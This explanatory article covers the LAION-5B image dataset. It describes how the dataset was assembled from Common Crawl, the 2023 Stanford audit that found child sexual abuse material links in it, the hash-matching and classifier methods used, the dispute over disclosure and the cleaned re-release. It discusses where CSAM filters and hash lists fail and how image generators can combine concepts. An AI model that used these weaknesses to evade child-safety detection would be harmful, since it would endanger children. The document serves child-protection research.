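# LAION-5B, Common Crawl and the child sexual abuse material found in 2023

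## How LAION built its image datasets from Common Crawl

LAION-5B is a public list of 5.85 billion images on the web, released in March 2022 by the German non-profit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network). Each entry, called an image-text pair, holds an image's web address, a caption and some metadata, but not the image itself. Developers trained image generators on parts of the list, most prominently Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable model that turns written descriptions into pictures. David Thiel's 2023 report for the Stanford Internet Observatory, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found many hundreds of entries that led to known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or video showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024) reported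 a total of more than 3,000 suspected entries, about a third of which outside organisations had confirmed. According to PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*, the Stanford group was concerned that the images probably make AI tools better at producing harmful pictures, and that their reuse reinforces the abuse of real victims, some of whom appear several times.

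LAION used software to select the images from Common Crawl, a general archive of the web, without anyone choosing them by hand. The software applied a series of checks, most of which were unrelated to whether an image was legal.

### Common Crawl and the case for an open dataset

Common Crawl is a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008, using software that visits pages and saves what the servers send back. It publishes the results as free snapshots, roughly one a month. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced that dataset, put a recent snapshot at about 3 billion web pages and 300 tebibytes of data.

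Common Crawl's *Get Started* guide describes the three formats in which each snapshot is available. WARC files hold the raw response from each site, WET files hold only the plain text of the page, and WAT files hold metadata about the page, including a list of its links. LAION used the WAT files because a program can read them much faster than the full pages. These files contain the web addresses of images but not the images themselves.

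LAION wanted this material because the best image models of the time were trained on data that nobody outside a few companies could see. In January 2021 OpenAI presented CLIP, a model that rates how well a text and an image match, and DALL-E, a model that generates images from text. OpenAI later let others download versions of CLIP but kept the 400 million image-text pairs used to train it private. The largest open collections then held around 10 million pairs, according to *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021), which announced LAION's first large dataset that August. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021), the short paper that followed, described the dataset's release as closing the gap to the private datasets.

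By 2022 the gap had opened again, because Google had trained a model called BASIC on 6.6 billion pairs. Schuhmann and colleagues complained that research on such models was concentrated in a few industrial laboratories. They also argued that open datasets help with safety, because outsiders can search an open dataset for faults and trace a model's bad behaviour back to its training data, which they can't do with a closed one. Volunteers did the work, and the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI sponsored it.

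### From web page to image-text pair

LAION's software first extracted every image tag with alt text from the WAT files. An image tag is the code that places a picture on a page, and alt text is text attached to the image for readers who cannot see it. Screen readers speak alt text aloud, and search engines use it to index the page. LAION used this text as captions, but its quality varied because some site owners fill the field with keywords to attract search engines and others leave a product code.

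LAION then had to download the images itself from the original sites. For LAION-5B, it kept a queue of about 500 million addresses in a database and ran some 300 small cloud computers at a time, each able to process 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that pace, 50 billion links would take four to six months, which roughly matches the collection period that Schuhmann and colleagues report, September 2021 to January 2022. Human review was not feasible at this scale, since a person looking at one image per second without sleep would need about 185 years to see the 5.85 billion in the final dataset.

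The software then removed captions of fewer than five characters, image files smaller than 5 kilobytes, images so large that they might crash the system, and duplicates. For LAION-400M, a duplicate meant the same web address with the same caption, so one image posted on several sites could appear in the list several times.

What remained went through CLIP. The model converts an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and converts a text into another list of the same length. OpenAI trained it so that an image and a fitting description receive lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure of that similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For an image embedding *a* and a text embedding *b*, it is

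cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The similarity lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a closer match. The version of CLIP that LAION used produces 512 numbers for each item, but this invented example uses three. Suppose a photograph of a dog in the snow has the embedding (2, 1, 2), and the caption "dog playing in snow" has (2, −2, 1). Multiplying the numbers in pairs and adding the products gives 4 − 2 + 2 = 4. Each embedding has a vector length of 3, so the similarity is 4 / (3 × 3), or about 0.44. If the page's alt text had been "free delivery on all orders", with the embedding (2, 1, −2), the sum would be 4 + 1 − 4 = 1 and the similarity about 0.11.

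LAION-400M kept pairs that scored at least 0.3, so the first caption would be kept and the second would not. Schuhmann and the other volunteers chose that threshold by looking at examples. In many cases 0.28 or 0.29 also seemed acceptable, but they chose the stricter 0.3. For LAION-5B, they lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English captions. For all other captions, they used a multilingual version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.26.

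This step removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs. Of these, 2.32 billion had English captions, 2.26 billion had captions in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion had captions whose language the software could not determine, often because the caption was only the name of a product or place.

These steps select for captions that fit their images. They do not check whether an image is lawful, so a criminal photograph with an accurate caption can pass. Excluding CSAM therefore required a separate filter.

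### The filter for illegal content in LAION-400M

LAION built a filter for illegal material. Schuhmann wrote that the project could not guarantee that Common Crawl was free of such material and felt obliged to try to remove it. The filter worked in two stages and reused the CLIP embeddings that the software had already computed.

In the first stage, the software looked for sexual content of any kind. It compared each image's embedding with the embeddings of a list of category words, some neutral and some sexual, and found the two closest words. It tagged the image "NSFW" (not safe for work) if both words were sexual, "unsure" if only one was, and "unlikely" if neither was.

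The second stage dealt only with images tagged "NSFW" or "unsure". The software dropped such an image if its caption contained words associated with children or teenagers. It also compared the image's embedding with a set of categories and dropped the image if a category associated with minors was among the two closest matches. A similar pass removed tagged items whose captions mentioned animals. Everything else, including ordinary pornography, stayed in the dataset with its tag.

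Schuhmann called this procedure very conservative, because inspection of the discarded items had turned up many harmless ones. LAION could afford to lose them, with so many more pairs waiting in the archive. But a look through the discards only reveals what a filter removes by mistake. To learn what it lets through, someone has to look at what is left, and LAION did that too, on a small scale. Its volunteers labelled 3,456 samples from the dataset by hand and compared their labels with the automatic tags:

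| | Explicit, by hand | Not explicit, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| **Tagged as explicit** | 4 | 73 |
| **Not tagged as explicit** | 8 | 3,371 |

The tagger caught 4 of 12 explicit images and raised 73 false alarms, a poor result for a tool that LAION had tuned to accept false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. This matters because the tagger ran first, and the software never checked images tagged "unlikely" for signs that they showed a child.

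With only twelve images, a standard 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 12 runs from about 10% to 65%, so the tagger's true detection rate may have been considerably higher or lower than one in three. Schuhmann also does not specify how the count treats the tag "unsure". If it was counted as a miss, some of the eight missed images would have reached the second stage. The samples came from the finished dataset and so could not include anything the child filter had already removed, which means the exercise tested the tagger but not the child filter.

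At LAION, Schuhmann judged the tagger's errors "not an issue" because explicit images made up less than 1% of the data. That is reasonable if the concern is stray pornography in a training set, but much less so for illegal content, where the absolute number matters. Eight misses in 3,456 would scale up to nearly a million untagged explicit images among LAION-400M's 413 million pairs, with a plausible range from 400,000 to 1.9 million. This figure covers explicit images of every kind and doesn't estimate how many showed a child. A sample of this size could hardly have provided that estimate, since the suspected entries that the Stanford audit later reported amount to about one in two million of LAION-5B.

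### What changed in LAION-5B

LAION again used a filter based on CLIP embeddings to detect illegal content in the larger dataset. Schuhmann and colleagues cover the filter in one sentence of their section on safety, and the announcement on LAION's website, *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), says only that the team had filtered such content "to the possible extent".

To label the images, LAION trained a new classifier that gives each one an NSFW score, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely the image is to be sexually explicit. The training images fell into five classes: neutral pictures, drawings and three kinds of sexual image. None of these classes concerned the age of the people shown. A second tool, Q16, marked other disturbing content such as violence.

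Beaumont reported that the new classifier was right about 96% of the time on 3,000 hand-labelled test images. Half of those images were explicit, whereas the classifier flagged only about 3% of LAION-5B, or roughly 175 million of its 5.85 billion images. If it missed 4% of that number, about 7 million explicit images would have a low score.

LAION also computed the classifier's scores only after it had settled which pairs to include, so it did not use the better tool to select them. For lawful content, this was deliberate. Schuhmann and colleagues tagged potentially offensive images rather than removing them, so that researchers could study them and each user could decide what to leave out.

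LAION was inconsistent about how far users could trust the tags. Beaumont wrote that the tags filtered out almost all unsafe results in LAION's search tool, which gave confidence that a generative model trained on the data would not produce unexpectedly unsafe images. The paper, published later that year, repeats this in an appendix, but its main text warns users not to rely on the tags to create a truly safe subset. The warning is sounder, because the tags had known error rates and the dataset contained billions of images.

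### Stable Diffusion and the research-only advice

The people who trained models therefore had to decide what to do about explicit images. Stable Diffusion's model cards (the fact sheets that developers publish with a model) describe what its developers decided.

| Version | Training data | Filter for explicit images in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | The English part of LAION-5B, then 170 million high-resolution images from the whole dataset | None listed |
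| 1.2 | Continued from 1.1 on English-captioned images chosen for size, visual appeal and lack of a watermark | None listed |
| 1.5 | Continued from 1.2 on another subset chosen for visual appeal | None listed |
| 2.0 | Trained afresh on a subset of LAION-5B | LAION's NSFW classifier, at a strict setting |
| 2.1 | Continued from 2.0 | The same classifier, at a looser setting |

The entries for the first versions come from CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, published by the research group that developed the model, and from a copy of Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. For version 1.2, the developers used the watermark score that LAION had attached to every dataset entry. They don't mention using the NSFW score in the same metadata. Both cards warn that LAION-5B contains adult material and that the model is unfit for products without further safety measures. The developers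 intended users to run version 1.5 with a safety checker, which compares each generated image with a set of explicit concepts but doesn't change what the model has learned.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists LAION's classifier as a filter on the training data, at a setting that the developers describe as conservative. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter dramatically reduced the number of people in the training data, and users struggled to generate convincing human figures. Within weeks the company loosened the setting and trained the model further. A developer might avoid a strict filter even when one is available, because a classifier that rarely misses an explicit image also discards many harmless photographs of people.

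LAION had advised against uses of this kind. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the dataset for academic research only, and in the datasheet attached to their paper they wrote that putting models trained on the unmodified data into production was "neither safe nor responsible". Schuhmann had given a similar warning about LAION-400M. These warnings were not binding, and LAION released its metadata under a Creative Commons licence, CC-BY 4.0, which permits commercial use and which Beaumont described as posing "no particular restriction". Stability AI, one of the dataset's sponsors, labelled Stable Diffusion 2 as intended for research purposes only, and in the post announcing version 2.1 it invited readers to open an account with DreamStudio, its public image service.

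## What the Stanford audit did and found

People who worked with LAION-5B had seen suspicious images and captions in it, but nobody had measured how much CSAM the dataset linked to. David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studies harm from online technology, began measuring this in September 2023. An outside tip prompted the work, although the first sample he checked in response produced no matches. Nine days after the report came out, Hendrix (2023) recorded Thiel's account of the method in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

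### Searching without looking

US law makes it a crime to search for, view or possess CSAM. Most American institutions, including Stanford, may not look at such images even to confirm what they are, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Searching LAION-5B for abuse images therefore risked breaking the law, and anyone who found one by accident had to report it. Thiel thought this helped explain why the question had stayed open for so long.

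Reporting hotlines may hold abuse images and use them to build detection tools, according to Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. These hotlines include the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). AI developers can generally get only digital fingerprints of the images, and the general public can get neither the images nor the fingerprints.

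Thiel arranged the audit so that other organisations handled the images. His team sent web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known CSAM. The service fetched each image and compared its fingerprint with those in a database. The team then passed the addresses of any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose analysts may lawfully open them. The analysts noted false alarms, the type of abuse shown, and cases where they couldn't judge the person's age. Nobody at Stanford viewed abuse content, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The team also reported the addresses to NCMEC.

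Thiel recalled that PhotoDNA accepted five requests per second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion entries would have taken about 37 years, and checking the roughly 175 million that LAION's classifier had flagged as explicit would have taken more than a year. The team had about three months and could check only some hundreds of thousands of entries, so the results depended heavily on which entries the team chose.

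### What a fingerprint can match

A file's fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that software computes from the file. Two organisations can compare hashes to check whether they have the same picture without exchanging it.

A cryptographic hash depends on every bit of the file. Identical copies have the same hash, but a copy saved at a different size has an unrelated one. A match is therefore very reliable, but hash matching can only find exact copies.

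A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like. PhotoDNA's method is more elaborate, but a simple example shows the principle. Suppose a black-and-white photograph is divided into four squares with brightnesses of 200, 40, 60 and 180. The average is 120. Each square brighter than the average becomes a 1 and each darker square becomes a 0, so the hash is 1001. A slightly lighter copy might measure 210, 50, 70 and 190, with an average of 130. Its perceptual hash is still 1001, but its cryptographic hash would be completely different from the original's.

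Because perceptual hashing tolerates small differences, it occasionally matches unrelated pictures. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024), a paper introducing another large image dataset, reports 92 PhotoDNA matches. The developers removed all 92 but thought they were probably false alarms, since Google's Gemini service had not flagged them. A general AI filter provides only weak evidence of whether a match is correct, so Thiel needed an organisation that could look at the images themselves.

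Both kinds of hash can find only images that a child protection organisation has already identified and fingerprinted.

### How the four methods fitted together

The team began with entries that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be explicit, and ran them through PhotoDNA. Thiel said these scores helped the audit. C3P then checked the matches. A false match would have inflated the count and misdirected the next step, a wider search that started from the confirmed matches.

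The wider search, called a nearest-neighbour search, relies on the CLIP embeddings that LAION had used to match images with captions. Images with similar subjects have similar embeddings, so software can start from one image and rank other entries by how close their embeddings are. Thiel compared this to a reverse image search by theme rather than exact appearance. The search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, including some that the first selection had missed, and the team sent these to PhotoDNA too.

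For images that PhotoDNA did not recognise, the team used a classifier from Thorn, a child safety non-profit. The classifier estimates how likely an image is to be CSAM, even if no hotline has seen it before. It ran in a temporary cloud environment, and the team sent the addresses of the highest-scoring images to C3P. Human verification was especially important for these images because a classifier's estimate alone would have been a poor basis for a count.

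Finally, NCMEC gave the team access to a list of cryptographic hashes of known CSAM. LAION's metadata contained exact hashes of its images, so the team could compare the two lists without downloading any images. Thiel called this "not the most desirable way to do it", because even a slight change to an image prevents a match. But the method was practical for a dataset that large, and it could identify an image even after the file had disappeared from the web.

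MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the report's figures for one segment of the dataset, which show how a few matches led to more:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| First PhotoDNA matches, sent to C3P | 27 |
| Further candidates from the nearest-neighbour search | 2,773 |
| Candidates still online | about 1,954 |
| Additional PhotoDNA matches among them | 88 |
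| Different images among those 88 matches | 43 |

The nearest-neighbour search more than quadrupled the number of matches in this segment, from 27 to 115. This suggests that a search based only on the explicit-content scores would have missed most of the material. In the last two rows, 88 entries led to only 43 different pictures because some images appeared up to eight times in the segment.

### The totals and why they are probably too low

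Thiel counted 3,226 suspected entries across the whole dataset. Outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, or roughly one in every 5.8 million entries in the dataset.

The other 2,218 entries may also include abuse material. Some of the links may have been dead by the time anyone could check them, and in some cases C3P's analysts could not tell whether a person was under 18. The Observatory said only that C3P confirmed matches "where possible". The 1,008 validated entries are therefore best read as a minimum, since the full list of 3,226 suspected entries includes an unknown number of mistakes.

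Press accounts from the same week give other totals. *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (David, 2023) reported at least 1,679 illegal images. 404 Media, which had received the study before publication, gave the totals of 3,226 and 1,008 but also mentioned at least 2,000 suspected entries that third parties had confirmed. None of these accounts explains the differences. Revisions are the most likely cause, since Stanford's catalogue lists six changes to Thiel's report in the week after publication and another in April 2024. Reporters may also have counted different combinations of methods. LAION (2024) still used the figure of 1,008 four months after the last revision, alongside its own count of 2,236 matching links.

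In the report, Thiel called the result a significant undercount. The hash lists that companies and hotlines use are incomplete, and classifiers for explicit content miss some images. He also had no access to the images LAION had downloaded, and many had since gone offline.

Thiel could estimate only the undercount caused by missing files. About 30% of the links that the team checked were dead. If those links had led to CSAM as often as the live ones, the true number would be about 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times what the team could find, which fits Thiel's estimate of 30% to 50% more. The real difference could be larger, because hosts presumably remove abuse images more often than other pictures. A developer who downloaded the images in 2022 to train a model may have received files that had vanished by the time Stanford looked.

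Thiel told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the dataset contained two to five times what the team had found. He did not base this range on a sample or a calculation, and he did not say whether it applied to the suspected or the validated entries. If he meant the suspected entries, the total would be about 6,500 to 16,000. LAION later disputed such extrapolations, although a count based on hash lists cannot show how much unknown material the dataset contained.

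LAION-5B was also unusual in being open to this kind of check. Thiel suspected that closed datasets had the same problem to varying degrees. Amazon has since made hundreds of thousands of reports to NCMEC after scanning its AI training data for matches with known CSAM, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

### Did the images change what the models could do?

The audit measured what was in a dataset, not what a model had learned from it, and the evidence on the second question is much less direct.

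Earlier in 2023, *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, had described how people used open image generators to produce CSAM. Researchers then thought that the models did this by combining what they had learned separately from adult pornography and harmless pictures of children (Fortune, 2023). Thiel's findings raised the possibility that the models had also learned from abuse images directly.

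He wrote that the amount of CSAM did not necessarily mean that it drastically influenced a model's output beyond the model's ability to combine concepts, but that it "likely does still exert influence". He was more specifically concerned about repeated images. A model trained many times on the same picture is more likely to produce something that resembles it, so repeated abuse images could lead to new pictures that look like a particular victim.

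A direct test would compare the output of two otherwise identical models, one trained with the abuse images and one without. Thiel's team did not run such a test and could not lawfully have done so. Kale and colleagues point out that generating CSAM is illegal in the US even to test a model's safety. Of the groups they discuss, only law enforcement agencies are allowed to do it, and those agencies may lack the money or expertise.

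Each version of Stable Diffusion was trained on only part of LAION-5B, so the totals for the dataset also do not show how many abuse images any particular model was trained on. Thiel attributed much of the early versions' ability to produce CSAM to the combination of explicit adult images and pictures of children in their training data.

Experiments with harmless substitutes support that explanation. Kale and colleagues trained image generators on pictures of blonde people and separate pictures of people wearing glasses. The models could then produce blonde people in glasses, although the training data contained no such picture. So a model can combine two concepts without an example of them together, but hair colour and glasses are much simpler than the concepts at issue here.

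*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested a much broader remedy than removing abuse images. Child safety organisations had recommended that developers remove all pictures of children from datasets that also contain adult sexual content. A model trained without pictures of children should have nothing to combine with what it has learned from pornography. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in for CSAM.

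The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in pictures and captions. The best method found 94% of them, which would still leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset with billions of entries. They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public image collections, and asked people to judge whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

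The study measured protection by the number of attempts a user would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If filtering halved *r* from 0.5 to 0.25 (invented numbers), a user who wanted a 95% chance of success would need 11 attempts instead of 5. The six extra attempts would take very little time.

Creţu and colleagues also found that filtering was only a small obstacle. It made the stand-in harder to generate, and the children in the pictures looked at least six years older, but at most 12 attempts were enough to produce one with high probability. Further training on pictures of children removed most of the remaining protection and could restore the missing concept even after perfect filtering. The researchers concluded that current filters offer limited protection for models that a company keeps on its own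 servers and none for models that anyone can download and modify. Filtering also made the models worse at depicting harmless subjects such as playgrounds.

Removing only abuse images is a much narrower measure, because it leaves both of the concepts that a model could combine. Creţu and colleagues therefore consider it necessary but insufficient. They did not compare models trained with and without abuse images, so the images in LAION-5B might still have made the output more realistic or closer to the appearance of real victims. But the study does give reason to doubt that a developer could delete a few thousand links and get a model that is unable to produce CSAM. The law and the harm to the people in the pictures are stronger reasons for deleting the links.

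How much filtering would be enough is an open question. Kale and colleagues ask whether removing, say, 99.9% of the relevant images would prevent a model from learning a concept. In their experiment, the models combined concepts well only after seeing enough examples of each, so a much better filter than the 94% one might have a larger effect. Removing the broader concept entirely can prevent simple prompts from producing it. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model, trained without pictures of people, that its developers could not prompt to generate people, but few users would want an image generator with that limitation.

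Researchers have also begun to look for ways to test models without producing illegal pictures. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* announced one such method in July 2026, developed by a team at MIT, Thorn and Boston University led by Vinith Suriyakumar. It examines adaptors, small add-ons that specialise an existing image generator for a particular kind of picture. In the underlying paper, *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), the researchers feed random numbers into the adapted model and record how its internal layers respond, without completing an image. A classifier then uses those responses to tell harmful adaptors from harmless ones. In the team's tests, it identified the adaptors specialised for CSAM with 100% accuracy. Another paper, *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), looks for similar signs in the numbers stored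 in the adaptor itself.

Such tools could help the websites that host models, at a time when the IWF is finding more AI-generated abuse images. It counted 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). But the tools detect what someone added to a model after its original training, so they cannot show how much Stable Diffusion learned from the abuse images in LAION-5B.

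## The withdrawal and the cleaned re-release

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, one day before Stanford published Thiel's report. It took LAION-5B down from its own website and Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported, and also withdrew the older LAION-400M. LAION described the withdrawal as temporary and, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, asked people to stop using the old dataset and delete their copies.

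In a statement that day, LAION (2023) also gave a legal reason. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it said that Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, required the immediate deletion of the CSAM data. Article 17 requires organisations to erase personal data in certain cases, such as when they have processed it unlawfully. A photograph of an identifiable child is personal data, but LAION held links rather than photographs, and it did not explain in the statement how the duty applied to each.

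The wording of LAION's response changed during these days. Gizmodo's *An Influential AI Dataset Contains Thousands of Suspected Child Sexual Abuse Images* quotes a version in which LAION worked with the IWF and others to "continually monitor and validate links" in its public datasets. The version on LAION's website says only that LAION was then working with the IWF to identify and remove suspect content. The more modest website version fits LAION's later log of the clean-up better, because the first list of IWF fingerprints in that log dates from February 2024.

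### The dispute over disclosure

In its August 2024 account, LAION objected that it had heard about the report from the news agency Bloomberg, one day before publication, and not from Stanford. It compared the findings to a software security flaw, which researchers normally report to the maker first so that it can be fixed before attackers learn about it. LAION argued that Stanford had known about the links for weeks or even months while the dataset stayed online.

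Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not communicated with LAION before the study's release, and said his team did not intend it as "some kind of gotcha". The team had, however, reported the image links to NCMEC and C3P, and the Stanford Internet Observatory announced that removal at the source was in progress. LAION could only stop distributing the links, whereas a host that deletes an image makes it unavailable to everyone who follows the link.

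Stanford could also have warned LAION privately in the autumn, which would have let LAION withdraw the dataset weeks earlier, before more people downloaded it. Thiel told Hendrix that the person who tipped off his team had been unable to get any action taken, but he did not give this as a reason for not warning LAION. LAION's complaint seems fair for those weeks. An earlier warning would not have affected the copies people had already downloaded since 2022, and LAION took the official versions offline before the report appeared.

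### Why deleting the links was difficult

Thiel had started the project hoping to find the abuse images and remove them from the dataset. He told Hendrix that this became more complicated because the datasets were in repositories with revision control, which records every change. If LAION had deleted a few thousand links, the change log would have listed exactly those links. Even if the log were hidden, anyone with an old copy could identify them by comparing it with the new one. Thiel was not sure whether publishing a list of those links would be legal.

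He concluded that a cleaned dataset would have to differ much more from the old one, for example by leaving out all explicit images or all pictures of children. He also told 404 Media that websites should no longer host the LAION datasets for download, except possibly for research copies.

LAION published the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had deleted about 65 million entries selected by a broad automatic filter, partly on the advice of child protection organisations. LAION knew of 2,236 suspect links, so it deleted roughly 29,000 entries for each one. The deleted entries include the suspect links, but comparing the two versions does not reveal which ones they are.

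LAION considers comparison with Re-LAION-5B safe enough to recommend as a cleaning method. Someone who holds an old copy of LAION-5B, or a smaller dataset derived from it, can delete every entry that is missing from the new release without downloading all of it or learning which links were suspect.

### Matching without opening a link

To find the suspect links, LAION obtained 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and C3P, and further hashes from Thiel. It compared them with hashes of the dataset's own images, which it had computed in early 2023 for another purpose. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had warned that someone could tamper with such a dataset by changing the image behind a link, and stored hashes make such a change detectable. In 2024 LAION could use these hashes to check its entries without opening any link. Nearly all the matches came from exact, cryptographic hashes of images.

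| Supplier of the hashes | Number of hashes | Matching entries in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Sum of the matches | | 2,861 |
| Total that LAION reports | | 2,236 |

LAION presents the three figures as if they added up to 2,236, but their sum is 625 higher, and LAION does not explain the difference. The most likely explanation is overlap, since an entry that matched two lists would be counted twice in the sum. Only 18 matches came from the IWF, so at most 18 entries can have matched all three lists. If overlap accounts for the whole difference, between 607 and 625 entries matched more than one list.

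The result depended heavily on who supplied the hashes. C3P's list was about six times as long as the IWF's but produced more than 60 times as many matches. Together the two lists matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 entries, so at least 1,089, or nearly half, must have matched only Thiel's much shorter list, which he had built by auditing this dataset.

### Whether 2,236 is an upper bound

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to potential CSAM known to the IWF and C3P. It also says the number "clearly refutes" claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links.

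The figure of 2,236 links is an upper bound in the sense that some were dead and no longer led to an image. But LAION's exact hashes would have missed any resized copy of a known abuse image. Some entries matched only Thiel's list, which suggests that such gaps were common, since his team had also used PhotoDNA and Thorn's classifier. A count of known images also cannot disprove an estimate that includes unknown ones.

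The matching may also have missed images that Stanford had already flagged. Thiel supplied 3,114 hashes, close to his total of 3,226 suspected entries, but only 1,714 entries in the dataset matched them, so at least 1,400 hashes matched nothing. LAION does not say why. Some websites may have replaced their files with slightly different versions between early 2023, when LAION computed its hashes, and Thiel's audit that autumn. If so, the broader deletion may still have removed many of the images that the matching missed.

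LAION also tried to estimate how many of the 2,236 links still worked. It subtracted the 1,008 that Stanford had validated as live in December 2023 and concluded that the remaining 1,228 were very likely dead, because Stanford had relied on the same information from C3P.

This does not follow. Thiel's team had sent only hundreds of thousands of entries to PhotoDNA, so it may never have tested some of the 1,228 links. Other links may have worked but led to images C3P could not classify. C3P and the IWF may also have identified some of the images only after the audit.

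If all 1,228 links were dead, 55% of the matched links would have stopped working, compared with about 30% of all the links Stanford checked. The higher rate is possible because hosts have strong reasons to remove abuse images. But LAION was worried that about 1,000 links to well-known material still worked more than a year after it assembled the dataset, which suggests that removal was often slow. More of the links may have died during 2024 as hosts responded to Stanford's reports.

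### The two versions and what they leave out

LAION released Re-LAION-5B in two versions. The "research" version leaves out the 65 million entries described above, or 1.1% of the original dataset. The "research-safe" version leaves out about 176 million, or 3.0%, because LAION also removed most of the sexually explicit images. LAION applies this stricter standard to all smaller datasets it derives from LAION-5B.

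Both versions are on Hugging Face behind an access form. Applicants must state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research. LAION strongly advised against industrial use and against building products on the unmodified data, but it chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. The original release's licence also permitted commercial use despite similar advice.

LAION also removed links to lawful pictures. In May 2024 Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children. These images were not CSAM, so LAION could look at them. It confirmed private information in only some of them but removed every entry that matched the reported links. Hash lists of abuse images would not have found these pictures, because the lists do not include ordinary family photographs. The 399 links came from one organisation's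 report, so they do not indicate how many similar pictures remain.

The announced removals do not fully explain the size of the release. LAION gives a total of 5,526,641,167 pairs, about 323 million fewer than the original 5.85 billion, but does not say which version this describes. If it is the research version, from which LAION removed 65 million entries, about 258 million missing entries are unexplained. If it is the research-safe version, from which LAION removed 176 million, about 147 million are unexplained. LAION may have dropped entries for which it had no stored hash, since it could not check them, but the announcement does not mention this. LAION also seems to have calculated the 65 million and 176 million from a rounded total of 5.8 billion, but the rounding changes them by only a few million, too little to explain the gap.

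Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. He said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. The company Runway had removed one of them, an early version of Stable Diffusion, from Hugging Face the day before the re-release.

LAION had no way to recall old copies of the dataset, and 404 Media reported in December 2023 that many were circulating publicly. Thiel's report warned that anyone who had downloaded the actual images, even as late as 2023, probably possessed thousands of illegal ones. In August 2024 LAION was still urging laboratories that used the old version to switch to the cleaned one. There seems to be no later public count of the surviving copies, and little public information on how widely researchers use either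 version in 2026.

### Hash lists and images that are on no list

LAION concluded from the clean-up that filters alone cannot reliably keep abuse images out of a dataset of this size. It advised anyone collecting images from the web to obtain hash lists from organisations such as the IWF and C3P. It also suggested that, in the longer term, these organisations could share their lists more widely by mixing the hashes of abuse images with many irrelevant ones, much as LAION had done with its deletions.

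The Stanford Internet Observatory had given similar advice but also recommended PhotoDNA, which would catch some altered copies. OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, lists an IWF matching service that is open to eligible small businesses and start-ups and takes little technical expertise to set up.

Neither kind of hash can find a new image. This limitation has become more serious as people use AI to generate abuse material, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), a post by ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software. Finding new images requires a classifier, such as the one from Thorn that Thiel's team used. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier trained with help from NCMEC, and offered it free to organisations it approves. The classifier also gives a separate signal for images that may be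 AI-generated.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. As a hypothetical example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 100, raising the share of correct flags from 10% to about 19%. It also reports that at fal, a company that runs AI image generators for other developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as CSAM that was new to them and on no list.

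The classifier does not work equally well for all children. OpenAI published its detection rates in a model card, a step that *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes as rare in this field. The main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with making the gap visible and note that competing classifiers may have similar gaps, but their developers do not publish such figures. ROOST adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

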